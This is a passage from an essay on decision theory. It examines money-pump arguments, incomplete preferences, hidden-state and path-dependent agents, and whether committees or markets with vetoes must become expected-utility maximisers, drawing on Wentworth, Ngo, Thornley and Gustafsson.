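Bewley argues that inertia protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from money pumps. Without inertia, an agent that chose haphazardly whenever it had a gap could go round in a circle. If offers come as surprises, each one the agent accepts becomes the new status quo, and the agent prefers it to the last, so it can never return to where it began with less money. If the agent foresees the offers, its choices may look intransitive, but it is following a plan that no other plan dominates. That plan can't end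 in a pump, because a plan that did would be dominated.

He treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. In his view, an agent could just as rationally pick an alternative that it cannot compare with the status quo. So the veto, rather than the gap in the agent's preferences, protects the agent from being pumped, and an agent could have the gap without the veto.

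A committee with vetoes also needs a status quo to fall back on. In Hedden's puzzle about the two boxes, a member who wants the safari and a member who wants the scuba holiday can veto each other's choice, but the committee doesn't yet have either holiday. It would need some other way to decide, such as a coin toss, and might leave the $50 behind. One version of Bewley's theory could supply a status quo, namely whatever the agent had already planned to do. If the committee plans on Monday to take the safari with the $50, the safari member can veto a change of plan on Tuesday.

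Inertia makes testable predictions. An agent that follows it should ask more to insure someone against a vague risk than it would pay for the same insurance. Bewley cites experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth that tend to confirm this difference, even when the buyer is the one who would suffer the loss. He acknowledges other explanations, including some based on what each side knows and how it expects the other to behave.

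People also tend to keep what they have when their choices involve no risk. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as several different agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off and leaves many claims about her preferences untestable. He proposes instead that her preferences may be incomplete and unchanging. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, also treats the resulting intransitive choices as compatible with rationality. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, extends this kind of explanation to the sunk cost effect and to the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something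 they own than they would pay to get it.

We can describe Wentworth's pizza agent in two ways. He first introduces it as preferring pepperoni when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. We can also describe it as a committee of two members whose preferences never change. The agent refuses the same swaps under both descriptions, but only the second gives us a fixed standard for judging whether a trade has left it worse off.

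## How does hidden state make path-dependent choices harmless?

The pizza agent's choices depend on what it holds. Some agents have path-dependent preferences, so their choices also depend on how they reached their current state. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, and the reverse if he has come from Philadelphia.

Whether the traveller pays to go from Boston to New York or from New York to Boston depends on whether he came from Washington or Philadelphia. A trader can't collect both payments on the same trip, because that would require changing where he came from. An observer who recorded only the cities he moved between would miss this and conclude that he prefers each city to the other, which would make him easy to exploit.

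### Splitting the states

Wentworth treats "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" as two different states that look the same from outside. The city is the visible state. The place where the trip began is a hidden state, an internal variable that an observer can't see but that affects the traveller's choices. The two together make up a full state. The same procedure works for other agents:

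1. Find a visible state in which the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there.
2. Split that state in two, one for each history.
3. Repeat until the agent's preferences among the full states no longer depend on its history.
4. Look for a cycle among the full states.

The traveller has four full states:

| Trip began in | When he is in New York | When he is in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | stays | pays to go to New York |
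| Philadelphia | pays to go to Boston | stays |

Buying a ticket moves him along a row of the table but never to the other row, so he pays for one journey at most and then stays where he is. Because there is no cycle, a committee whose members must all agree can represent his preferences, just as it could represent the pizza agent's.

Some agents still have cycles after we split their states. Suppose another traveller always wants to go back to the city he has just left. When he arrives in New York from Boston, he pays to return to Boston, and once there he pays to return to New York. Splitting each city by where he last was doesn't remove the cycle. "New York, from Boston" still leads to "Boston, from New York" and back again, so an airline could charge him until his money ran out.

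Wentworth says that his own traveller cannot have a preference between the two New Yorks, because he can't get from one to the other. Even if the traveller wished his trip had begun elsewhere, nobody could offer him that exchange, so the wish would never affect what he pays for.

### Resetting the hidden state

The traveller is safe only while nobody can tamper with his hidden state. Suppose he has a poor memory and checks his luggage tag to see where his trip began, and a dishonest ticket clerk can swap the tag at no cost. The traveller is in Boston with a Washington tag, so he pays $10 to go to New York. The clerk gives him a Philadelphia tag, and he pays $10 to go back to Boston. The clerk then puts the Washington tag back. The traveller is in the same full state as before, except that he has lost $20, and the clerk can repeat the cycle.

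If he knew about the swaps in advance, he would refuse to buy the first ticket. But the clerk could still threaten him. Suppose he is happy in New York with a Washington tag, and the clerk asks for $5 to leave the tag alone. If the traveller refuses, he will end up paying $10 to go to Boston, which he now considers worse than losing $5. So he pays the $5, much like the dean's candidate in the upfront pump.

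This doesn't show that the traveller's preferences are incoherent. Even a fully consistent agent may pay to stop someone from tampering with its wants or beliefs if the tampering would lead it to do things it now wants to avoid. Gustafsson's argument assumes that an agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last, so it doesn't cover losses that arise when a trader changes them. The traveller still loses money, and a forecaster should expect an agent like him to guard his luggage tag.

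### A market with two traders

Wentworth's main example of hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders in a financial market. He regards markets as the classic case of a system that nobody can exploit, but notes that a market does not in general have a utility function.

A market with only two traders is a simple example. The apple lover always spends 80% of his wealth on apples and the rest on bananas. The banana lover spends 20% of hers on apples and the rest on bananas. Together they hold 10 apples and 10 bananas.

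Let w be the apple lover's share of the traders' total wealth. Together, the traders spend a share 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) of that wealth on apples and 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) on bananas. Since there are as many apples as bananas, the price of an apple in bananas is the first share divided by the second.

| Apple lover's share of wealth | Price of an apple | Apple lover holds | Banana lover holds |
|---|---|---|---|
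| 50% | 0.50/0.50 = 1 banana | 8 apples, 2 bananas | 2 apples, 8 bananas |
| 75% | 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.86 bananas | 9.2 apples, 4.3 bananas | 0.8 apples, 5.7 bananas |

Someone who saw only the market's total holdings would see 10 apples and 10 bananas in both cases, even though the market's preferences differ. Suppose an outsider offers to trade small amounts of fruit at 1.5 bananas per apple. If the traders are equally wealthy, an apple is worth only 1 banana to them, so they sell him apples. If the apple lover has 75% of the wealth, they buy apples from him instead.

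The difference also appears if the price is fixed and the holdings can change. Suppose an outside supplier will exchange any amount of fruit at one banana per apple. If the traders have equal wealth, the market will stay at 10 apples and 10 bananas. If the apple lover has 75% of the wealth, the market will end up with 13 apples and 7 bananas.

The distribution of wealth depends on what happened earlier. For example, if an outsider once sold some fruit cheaply, the trader who got to him first may be the richer one today. The traders won't reverse this voluntarily unless they had already signed a contract to share their gains. The banana lover would refuse to move from equal wealth to a distribution in which the apple lover is richer, because he would end up with less of both fruits. The apple lover would refuse the move back for the same reason. The market therefore has a preferential gap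 between two full states with the same total holdings.

### Why nobody can pump the market

Suppose the traders accept an outside offer only if they can divide the resulting goods so that neither is worse off than before. Suppose also that they have divided their goods efficiently, so that no other division of the same goods would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Both rows of the table meet this condition. We can then prove that no series of accepted offers will leave the market with its original goods minus some fruit:

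1. Each accepted offer leaves both traders at least as well off as before, so any series of accepted offers does too.
2. Suppose that such a series left the market with its original goods minus some fruit.
3. If we gave the missing fruit back to one of the traders, that trader would be better off than at the start and the other would be no worse off.
4. The traders would then hold exactly their original goods, in a division that is better for one of them and worse for neither.
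5. But they had divided those goods efficiently, so no such division exists.

The proof works for any number of traders and goods, as long as some trader would want whatever is missing. Like the pizza committee, the traders don't need to know which offers are coming. But they are more flexible than the committee because they can compensate each other. An outside trade that would hurt the banana lover can still go ahead if the apple lover gives her enough fruit to make up for it.

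The proof fails if the traders have not divided their goods efficiently. Suppose the apple lover has all 10 bananas and the banana lover has all 10 apples. A broker could take all the fruit, give 7 apples and 2 bananas to the apple lover and 2 apples and 7 bananas to the banana lover, and keep one of each. Both traders are better off, but the market has less of both fruits. The traders could have exchanged fruit directly without losing any to the broker.

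In the discussion of *What's a market?*, Wentworth argues that a market's key properties come from efficiency and don't require voluntary exchange. If a central planner achieved an efficient allocation, the economy would behave like a market. If the planner also refused any outside trade that left someone worse off, then by the same proof nobody could money-pump the economy.

An outsider could pump the two traders if he could tax one and pay the other. While the apple lover has 75% of the wealth, the pair will buy a small amount of apple at 1.8 bananas per apple. The outsider then moves wealth to the banana lover until the two have equal wealth, and the pair will sell the same amount back at 1.1 bananas per apple. He has gained 0.7 bananas for each apple traded, and can move the wealth back and repeat. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the tax made the apple lover worse off without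 his agreement.

### What it means to have no representative agent

Economists say that a market has a representative agent if a single imaginary consumer, with fixed preferences and all the market's wealth, would always demand the same goods as the traders do together. The fruit market has no such agent, because a single consumer with 10 apples and 10 bananas would value an apple at one number of bananas, but its value in this market is 1 or 1.86 bananas, depending on who is rich.

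The market would have a representative agent if both traders spent the same share of their wealth on apples, because it would then not matter who was richer. It would also have one if the distribution of wealth never changed. For example, if the apple lover always had 75% of the wealth, the market would behave like a consumer who spends 65% of his wealth on apples.

When a market has no representative agent, we can't predict its choices from its total holdings, but that doesn't make it erratic or easy to exploit. Wentworth thinks this matters when we expect competition or evolution to produce agents with utility functions. These pressures may eliminate agents that spend resources only to end up where they started, but he argues that they usually don't penalise path dependence itself.

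### What an agent has learned

An agent's memory of past experience is another kind of hidden state. Suppose a diner has a mushroom pizza worth $5 to her. She has never tried olives, and thinks an olive pizza is equally likely to be worth $8 or $2 to her. The restaurant will swap one pizza for the other for 50 cents, as often as she likes, and she will know after one bite whether she likes olives.

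If she swaps and likes the olives, she keeps an $8 pizza. If not, she pays another 50 cents to get her $5 pizza back. On average she ends up with a pizza worth $6.50 and pays 75 cents in fees, so she comes out 75 cents ahead. An expected-utility maximiser who cared only about the pizza and the money would therefore try the olives.

Half the time, however, she will end up with the mushroom pizza she started with and a dollar less. She has learned that she dislikes olives and will refuse them next time, but an observer who recorded only her pizza and her money would think the restaurant had pumped her. For this reason, Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that an agent's state has to include its memories. Otherwise, anyone who left a good place for a bad one to learn something, and then came back, would seem incoherent.

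The diner has a single utility function, so path dependence does not show that an agent is really a committee. She would not make the round trip if she knew in advance how olives tasted, whereas the market's two traders could know everything about apples and bananas and still disagree about who should be rich.

Describing what an agent has learned can take many states. Suppose another diner always prefers a topping she hasn't tried to the one she is eating. Her full state is her current topping and the set of others she has tried. With n toppings there are n × 2^(n−1) such states, or 5,120 for ten toppings. She will pay for at most nine swaps among those ten, because the set of toppings she has tried can only grow. If she forgot what she had tried, she would start paying again.

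### Can splitting excuse any behaviour?

Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks just like the dean's office case, except that the agent never returns to quite the same state. It is a little older, it may be sunburnt, and it remembers the trip. If we count all of these as differences in its state, its choices contain no cycle. But then nobody's choices could ever contain a cycle, since nobody faces exactly the same choice twice.

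Many round trips are harmless. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who flew out and back. The passenger isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah takes the argument further in his criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. For any agent, we can list what it would do after every possible history, then assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it always does what the list says and 0 to every other history. The agent maximises this utility function by doing what it would have done anyway. The same construction works for a chess champion, for the dean's candidate as he hands over his $60, and for a robot that only twitches. So if we know only that an agent maximises some utility function over histories, we can't predict anything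 about how it will behave.

Ngo points out that we would rule out some reasonable goals if we tried to avoid this by requiring the agent to care only about the state of the world at a given moment. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, but in any given year there may be no way to tell whether someone read it in an earlier one. He also reports Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

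Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and instead use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence over momentary states and over whole histories, though he still stood by the broad argument.

### Which differences may count?

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the case of Maurice, the traveller who didn't want to look cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reports that John Broome considers two ways to stop finer descriptions from excusing every violation of transitivity:

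- We may count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- We may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way.

Under either rule, Wentworth's traveller needs a reason to care where he came from. It isn't enough that his trips began in different places. He might, for example, find Philadelphia too much like New York and want a change. Without such a reason, his preferences between New York and Boston contradict each other.

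Gustafsson's rule for treating two outcomes as the same is close to the first of these, but his coffee drinker seems to be a problem for it. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump would then be the same outcome as three, although she can easily taste the difference. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

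These rules let the axioms rule out some patterns of choices again, but only because someone decides which differences it is reasonable to care about. Broome thinks this defeats moderate Humeanism, the view that reason can criticise preferences only for being inconsistent with one another. Both of his rules forbid certain preferences taken on their own, so a moderate Humean can't accept either and, Broome argues, must allow any pattern of choices or give up the view.

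Mamou disagrees. He argues that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and that we need a separate theory to judge whether the description is correct.

The philosopher James Dreier suggested a test that a moderate Humean could accept. We ask Maurice whether he would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. If he would, he cares what the alternative is, and his preferences are rational. Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Because she loves skiing, she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else she could have done, so she fails Dreier's test. Yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

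I think the most useful part of Mamou's reply for a forecaster is the shift from what an agent may reasonably care about to what it actually cares about, which we can investigate.

### Deciding in advance what has value

Another way to restore content is to specify what the utility function depends on before looking at the agent's choices. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this for an agent that moves from state to state and values only the state it ends in. Suppose the agent can reach any state from any other at every step, but always stays where it is. If this is the best policy, the state it starts in must be at least as good as all the others it could have reached. This is true for every starting state, so always staying put can be the best policy only if the agent values all states equally.

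The theorem therefore excludes some behaviour, though its author accepts that it would exclude none if we could also reward the agent for what it does along the way. But nobody can money-pump an agent that never moves. Such an agent behaves like a committee in which at least one member vetoes each proposal. The theorem shows that a single ranking of final states can explain the agent's choices only if it ranks them all equally, but not that the agent pays for anything it could have kept for free.

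The result also depends on what we include in a state. If each state contains a complete record of how the agent got there, no two routes lead to the same final state. For any policy, we can then find values that make it the best one, so the theorem rules out no policies.

### Evidence of a hidden state

We should therefore believe in a hidden state only if it helps to predict choices other than the ones we introduced it to explain. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests judging this by comparing two programs that predict what the twitching robot will do. One prints that it twitches again. The other models the universe and gives the robot a utility function that rewards whatever its twitching brings about. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the utility function adds nothing.

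If we explained the traveller's choices by inventing a new hidden state for every trip, we would only be listing his trips. A better explanation uses one variable, the city where the trip began, and states in advance how it will affect his choice, so it can turn out to be wrong. If he chose by tossing a coin, the chance that twenty trips would all fit the explanation is about one in a million.

Sometimes we can measure the hidden state directly. If the traders' accounts show that the apple lover has 75% of the wealth, we can predict that an apple will cost about 1.86 bananas. We can also predict that the price will fall to about 0.93 if the number of apples doubles and the distribution of wealth stays the same. If an apple sold for 3 bananas instead, we would have to look for another explanation. In this market we could also work out the distribution of wealth from the price. But if there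 were a third trader who spent half his wealth on each fruit, several distributions could produce the same price, so we would need to see the accounts.

We can also change the supposed cause and see whether the choices change. Mamou reports an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. If politeness explains the cycle, the guest should take the big apple over the small one when nobody will eat the other piece. A guest who still takes the small apple must have some other reason or have cyclic preferences.

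The traveller's starting city cannot change during a trip. So if he pays to go from Boston to New York and then pays to go back on the same trip, we can't explain it by where he started. He may have learned something in New York that changed his mind. But then we should be able to find out what it was, and we should expect him not to pay to learn it again.

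## Does a committee waste resources by refusing trades?

Nobody can make a committee with vetoes pay for what it already has, but the committee can still miss out on something better. Suppose the pizza committee has a pepperoni pizza, A. The restaurant offers to swap it for a mushroom pizza, B. If the committee accepts, the restaurant will then offer to swap B for A+, which is a pepperoni pizza plus a dollar. The pepperoni member vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A and never gets the offer of A+, which both members prefer to A.

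Nobody has exploited the committee, which has, if anything, saved the restaurant a dollar. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses this single-sweetening case against a policy Wentworth proposed in *Why Subagents?*. Under that policy, an agent trades only for something it prefers to what it has. This protects the agent from the risk of ending up with A− in Chang's pump, but here it leaves the agent with A when A+ was available.

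Looking ahead doesn't help the members. Suppose each cares much more about its topping than about a share of a dollar. Once the committee had the mushroom pizza, the mushroom member would veto a swap back to pepperoni, even with a dollar added. The pepperoni member foresees this and vetoes the first swap. Both would be better off if the mushroom member could promise to allow the second swap. Whether the committee wastes the dollar therefore depends on whether its members can make and keep promises.

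### Safe from pumps, but not taking every gain

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, pressed this point on Wentworth and later wrote up their conversation as a stylised dialogue. Both sides distinguish a system that nobody can pump from one that also takes every certain gain. Suppose a system won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can pump it with these offers, but it would have gained a mushroom by accepting both. Soares grants that safety from pumps doesn't give a system a utility function unless the system also takes gains like this one.

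In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that competition gives systems an obvious reason not to let others drain their resources, but no equally strong reason to take every gain. His example is a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. It refuses both of these trades, because each would leave one of them worse off:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms |
| The other trade | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms |
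| Both trades | gains 2 peppers | no change |
| Both trades, and Alice gives Bob a pepper | gains 1 pepper | gains 1 pepper |

Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both trades and share the peppers, as in the last row. If the market gave them no way to share them, he thinks they would fight to create one.

Sometimes they don't need the payment. Suppose an outsider will offer one of two deals, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. Whoever would lose the dollar has a reason to veto the deal when it comes. But if Alice and Bob agree beforehand to accept whichever deal they get, each gains almost $500,000 on average.

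Wentworth asks how the traders should choose among possible deals. They can't just pick the one with the highest total utility, because multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would leave her preferences the same but might change which deal has the highest total. Soares agrees, and says the traders also need some idea of what each of them considers fair.

By the end, Wentworth has partly conceded the point about capable traders, and Soares has conceded that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth gives the example of the pancreas and the thalamus, which are not going to start trading energy with each other.

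### John and David's contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) generalizes Soares's objection. Wentworth had claimed in 2019 that an agent can refuse to trade either of two toppings for the other without following a dominated strategy. He now writes that Soares "convinced me that it's wrong".

They imagine themselves, as John and David, sharing a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
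|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to swap John and David's pizza for a different one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

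They could agree to waive these two vetoes. If they had a mushroom pizza and knew that both offers were coming, one after the other, the agreement would get them the pepperoni. Usually they can't be sure that both offers will come. If they can often swap anchovy for pepperoni but rarely mushroom for anchovy, David will give up a lot of anchovy and get little back.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each waiver applies. John and David set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and they draw the random numbers when they sign the contract.

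Suppose John and David will get at most one of the two offers. With probability 0.2, they will have a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy. With probability 0.4, they will have an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. Under the contract, John always waives his veto, and David waives his veto half the time.

| What happens | Probability | Without the contract | With the contract |
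|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy offered for mushroom | 0.2 | mushroom | anchovy |
| Pepperoni offered for anchovy, David waives | 0.2 | anchovy | pepperoni |
| Pepperoni offered for anchovy, David vetoes | 0.2 | anchovy | anchovy |
| Neither offer | 0.4 | no difference | no difference |

In the first three rows, they get anchovy with a total probability of 0.4, whether or not they sign. The contract moves a probability of 0.2 from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them values pepperoni one unit more than mushroom, so each gains 0.2 units on average.

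If David always waived his veto instead, he would gain nothing on average, while John would gain 0.6. Keeping the chance of anchovy fixed prevents this. With that chance fixed, they also don't need to know how strongly John dislikes anchovy or how much David loves it, because the overall change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

The method works whenever an agent prefers B to A, has no preference between C and either of them, and might receive the relevant offers. Any gap that survives a small sweetening has this form, with A+ in place of B. To find the right probabilities, we first assume that both waivers are certain to apply. If this makes C less likely than before, we lower the probability of the waiver that leads away from C until C is as likely as it was. If it makes C more likely, we do the same with the waiver that leads to C. In the example, two certain waivers would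 cut the chance of anchovy from 0.4 to 0.2, so we reduce the probability of David's waiver to 0.5.

Once no such trio of options remains, the agent's options fall into tiers. The agent prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one, and has no preference within a tier. We can number the tiers and use the numbers as a utility function. John and David reach this point whatever the result of David's draw. If he waives his veto, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy share a tier. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with gaps has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

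### Better odds without a better pizza

In the single-sweetening case, the committee missed a guaranteed gain. The contract gives John and David better odds, but no row of the table shows them getting a pizza that both prefer to the one they would otherwise have had. In the first row John gets a pizza he likes less, and in the second row David does. They sign because each maximises his own expected utility.

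It is less clear what a single person should do if she prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a gap between anchovy and each of them. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that disagree about such cases:

- Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of getting outcomes she prefers. She must therefore prefer the contract, which gives her pepperoni with the probability that she would otherwise have had of mushroom.
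- Statewise Maximality allows her not to disprefer a gamble if it is certain not to give her a result she disprefers. She may therefore refuse the contract, because in every row she has either the same pizza as she would have had with it or one that she can't rank against it.

Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers a similar principle, that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that includes this principle will violate transitivity.

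The first two rows of the table are equally likely, so swapping their results in the column without the contract would not change her chance of getting each pizza. It seems she should therefore be indifferent between the original column and the rearranged one. But the contract is better than the rearranged column, because it gives her the same pizza in the first row and pepperoni instead of mushroom in the second. By transitivity, she should also prefer the contract to the original column, even though the original column never does worse than the contract.

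If Stochastic Dominance is right, she may not plan to refuse both swaps. She may still plan to accept only the anchovy-for-mushroom swap, only the pepperoni-for-anchovy swap, or both, since she has no preference among these plans. The principle doesn't determine how she should fill the gap in her preferences.

### What the contract depends on

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several ways it might fail. For example, John and David may disagree about which offers are coming. Suppose John expects a swap from mushroom to anchovy with probability 0.4 and a swap from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 0.1, while David expects the reverse. Each then expects to honour his own waiver often and to benefit rarely from the other's. With their utilities, John will sign only if David is more than twice as likely to waive his veto as John is, and David will sign only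 if John is more than twice as likely to waive his, so no contract of this kind satisfies both. John and David could instead bet on their forecasts or insure each other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that such deals might rescue the argument, but they don't work one out.

The offers must also have some chance of being made. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David's waiver is worthless to John, and the two have nothing to gain from a contract. In discussion, Wentworth accepted that a committee would then have no reason to complete its preferences.

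John and David also need a way to enforce the contract. Suppose someone offers them anchovy for their mushroom pizza. John has promised not to object, but he now prefers to break his promise. In the example no other offer will follow, so David can't reward him for keeping his promise. If the contract can't be enforced, John will veto the trade, so David has no reason to sign.

Soares thinks that people with a good enough decision theory would keep such a bargain without enforcement. But John would then be acting against a strict preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The owner of the egg could stick to her plan without acting against a strict preference, because the plan only settled choices that her preferences left open.

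The bargaining also has to be easy. If John always waives his veto, both gain on average as long as David waives his with a probability between a quarter and one. John wants that probability to be close to one, while David wants it close to a quarter. If neither knows the other's utilities, each may exaggerate how much he is giving up, and they may never agree. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that the committee would then be left with dominated preferences. Even if John and David agree on terms, they won't make a contract that costs them more than they gain from it.

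Wentworth and Lorell say that if a market has no representative agent, someone could earn a share of the gains by arranging the missing contracts. They expect most of the work to be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see. That may be right, but such work is expensive, which is a reason to expect that many of these contracts don't exist.

Another problem is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They accept or refuse each pizza as if no more offers were coming, but they sign the contract only because they expect more offers. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia". It makes sense if a designer or evolution, rather than John and David themselves, set their preferences before they began trading. Otherwise, they should think ahead in both cases.

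If they do, how much they want a pizza will depend on what they can exchange it for. If many vegetarians would trade them sausage for mushroom, they might accept a mushroom pizza that neither of them wants to eat. Its value to them falls as the time left for trading runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that fixed one ranking of pizzas at the start would soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two should commit to a policy that responds to news. Under such a policy, the ranking they act on will keep changing.

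### Are the gaps to blame, or the veto?

Thornley replied that the argument defeats only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. An agent can instead follow the Caprice Rule, under which it considers future options as well as past ones and doesn't settle for anything it likes less than an option it can get later. If John and David followed this rule and knew that they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they would not settle for mushroom. They would take the anchovy, despite having no joint preference for it, and could then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni. They would avoid the dominated result without completing their preferences.

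If they don't know about the pepperoni, Thornley says, missing it gives them no reason to change their preferences, because they never find out that they missed it. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Whether or not an agent knows about a gain, then, it has no reason to give up its gaps, since it can keep them and still take any gain it knows about.

Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, the two may know only that a pepperoni offer might follow. In response, Thornley treats the first swap as a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. If they prefer the gamble to the mushroom, they should take it. If they have no preference, he thinks they may either take the gamble or keep the mushroom, and neither choice is dominated.

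One reader objected that taking the gamble is never worse than keeping the mushroom and sometimes better, since anchovy is no worse than mushroom and pepperoni is better. Thornley replied that having no preference between two outcomes is not the same as ranking them equally, and that an agent which ignored the difference would end up with cyclic preferences. His example works with the egg and the album. Suppose the owner prefers any gamble that gives her something better on one side of a coin and something she can't compare on the other. Then she prefers:

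1. the album to a toss that gives her the album less a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails;
2. that toss to the egg;
3. the egg to a toss that gives her the egg less a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails;
4. that toss to the album.

Following this principle to avoid forgone gains would therefore expose her to the dean's pump.

Thornley concedes that a far-sighted designer might do well to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. But he says people usually take such arguments to show something different, that a capable agent will see for itself that it has to maximise utility.

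A complete ranking doesn't stop a short-sighted agent from missing gains either. Suppose John and David have signed their contract, David's draw requires him to waive his veto, and they now rank all five pizzas. They have pepperoni, and a vegetarian will soon offer sausage for mushroom. If someone offers them mushroom for their pepperoni, they refuse because they prefer pepperoni, so they never get the sausage. They need foresight to get it, and with enough foresight a single mind could have taken the earlier gain without completing its preferences.

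A committee of separate people is in a harder position than one person with a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, who can follow the Caprice Rule without acting against any preference. David prefers anchovy, so he must give up something he wants if the committee is to move on to pepperoni. The committee therefore needs an agreement of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe, or at least enough trust to do without one. But if the members know what offers are coming, the agreement only has to cover those offers, not every other disagreement they might have.

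### Is a forgone gain a fault?

So far we have assumed that it is bad to end up with A when A+ was available. Gustafsson's endless series of improving offers tests this assumption, because any agent that prefers more money to less must forgo some sure gain when facing it. Critics use the same series to argue that money-pump arguments prove too much. The agent prefers each new offer to what it has, so it should seemingly accept them all, but an agent that never stops must return its winnings and pay a penalty.

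Gustafsson answers that an agent using backward induction can't be rationally required to accept every offer. Suppose it were. At the first offer, it would predict that it would accept all the others and end up paying the penalty. It would do better to refuse and keep A, so rationality would require it to refuse the first offer, which contradicts the supposition. He then adds a rule against choosing an option that might, through permissible later choices, turn out worse than anything the alternative could permissibly lead to. With this rule, the agent isn't even permitted to accept every offer.

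Stopping at the first chance is sometimes a mistake. Suppose the penalty is $2 and the trader begins by asking for $1 to leave the agent alone. An agent that always stopped at the first chance would pay the dollar, though it could have refused and then left with A.

Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing to pay and then walking away with A. Any reason to trade further would be a reason either to go on forever or to stop after a particular number of trades, and no number is special. The agent might pick an enormous number in advance, but on reaching it would see no reason to stop. It could instead use a random device to decide whether to stop, with a small probability of stopping at each offer. It would then be certain to stop eventually and avoid the penalty, provided it followed the result and didn't roll again.

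An agent that follows Gustafsson's suggestion forgoes every gain in the series but avoids paying for what it could have kept. An agent must also forgo some gain in a single choice if it has infinitely many options and there is always a better one than the one it picks.

His argument doesn't excuse the pizza committee. The endless series has no best place to stop, but the restaurant makes only two offers, and the committee can get A+ by accepting both. We could say that forgoing a sure gain is a fault only when the agent could have avoided forgoing any sure gain. Under this weaker principle, the committee would still be at fault, but the agent in the endless series would not.

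It would not count against having gaps, however. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that an agent with gaps need never forgo a sure gain when it chooses among finitely many plans with certain outcomes. So if a single agent forgoes the dollar, we can blame the way it chooses rather than its preferences. In a real committee, it is hard to blame either member. The pepperoni member expects to end up with mushroom if it approves the first swap, and once the committee has mushroom, the mushroom member has no reason to trade it away. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each chooses sensibly given what the other will do, but together they lose a dollar that a binding promise would have gained them.

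## Does avoiding sure loss make an agent an expected-utility maximiser?

Most of the options so far have been certain outcomes, such as a contract, an egg or a pizza. An expected-utility maximiser must also rank gambles consistently. The main requirement for this is independence, which means that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two options must not change which one the agent prefers.

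In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described four lotteries that many people rank in a way no expected-utility maximiser could. Gustafsson gives them in dollars:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
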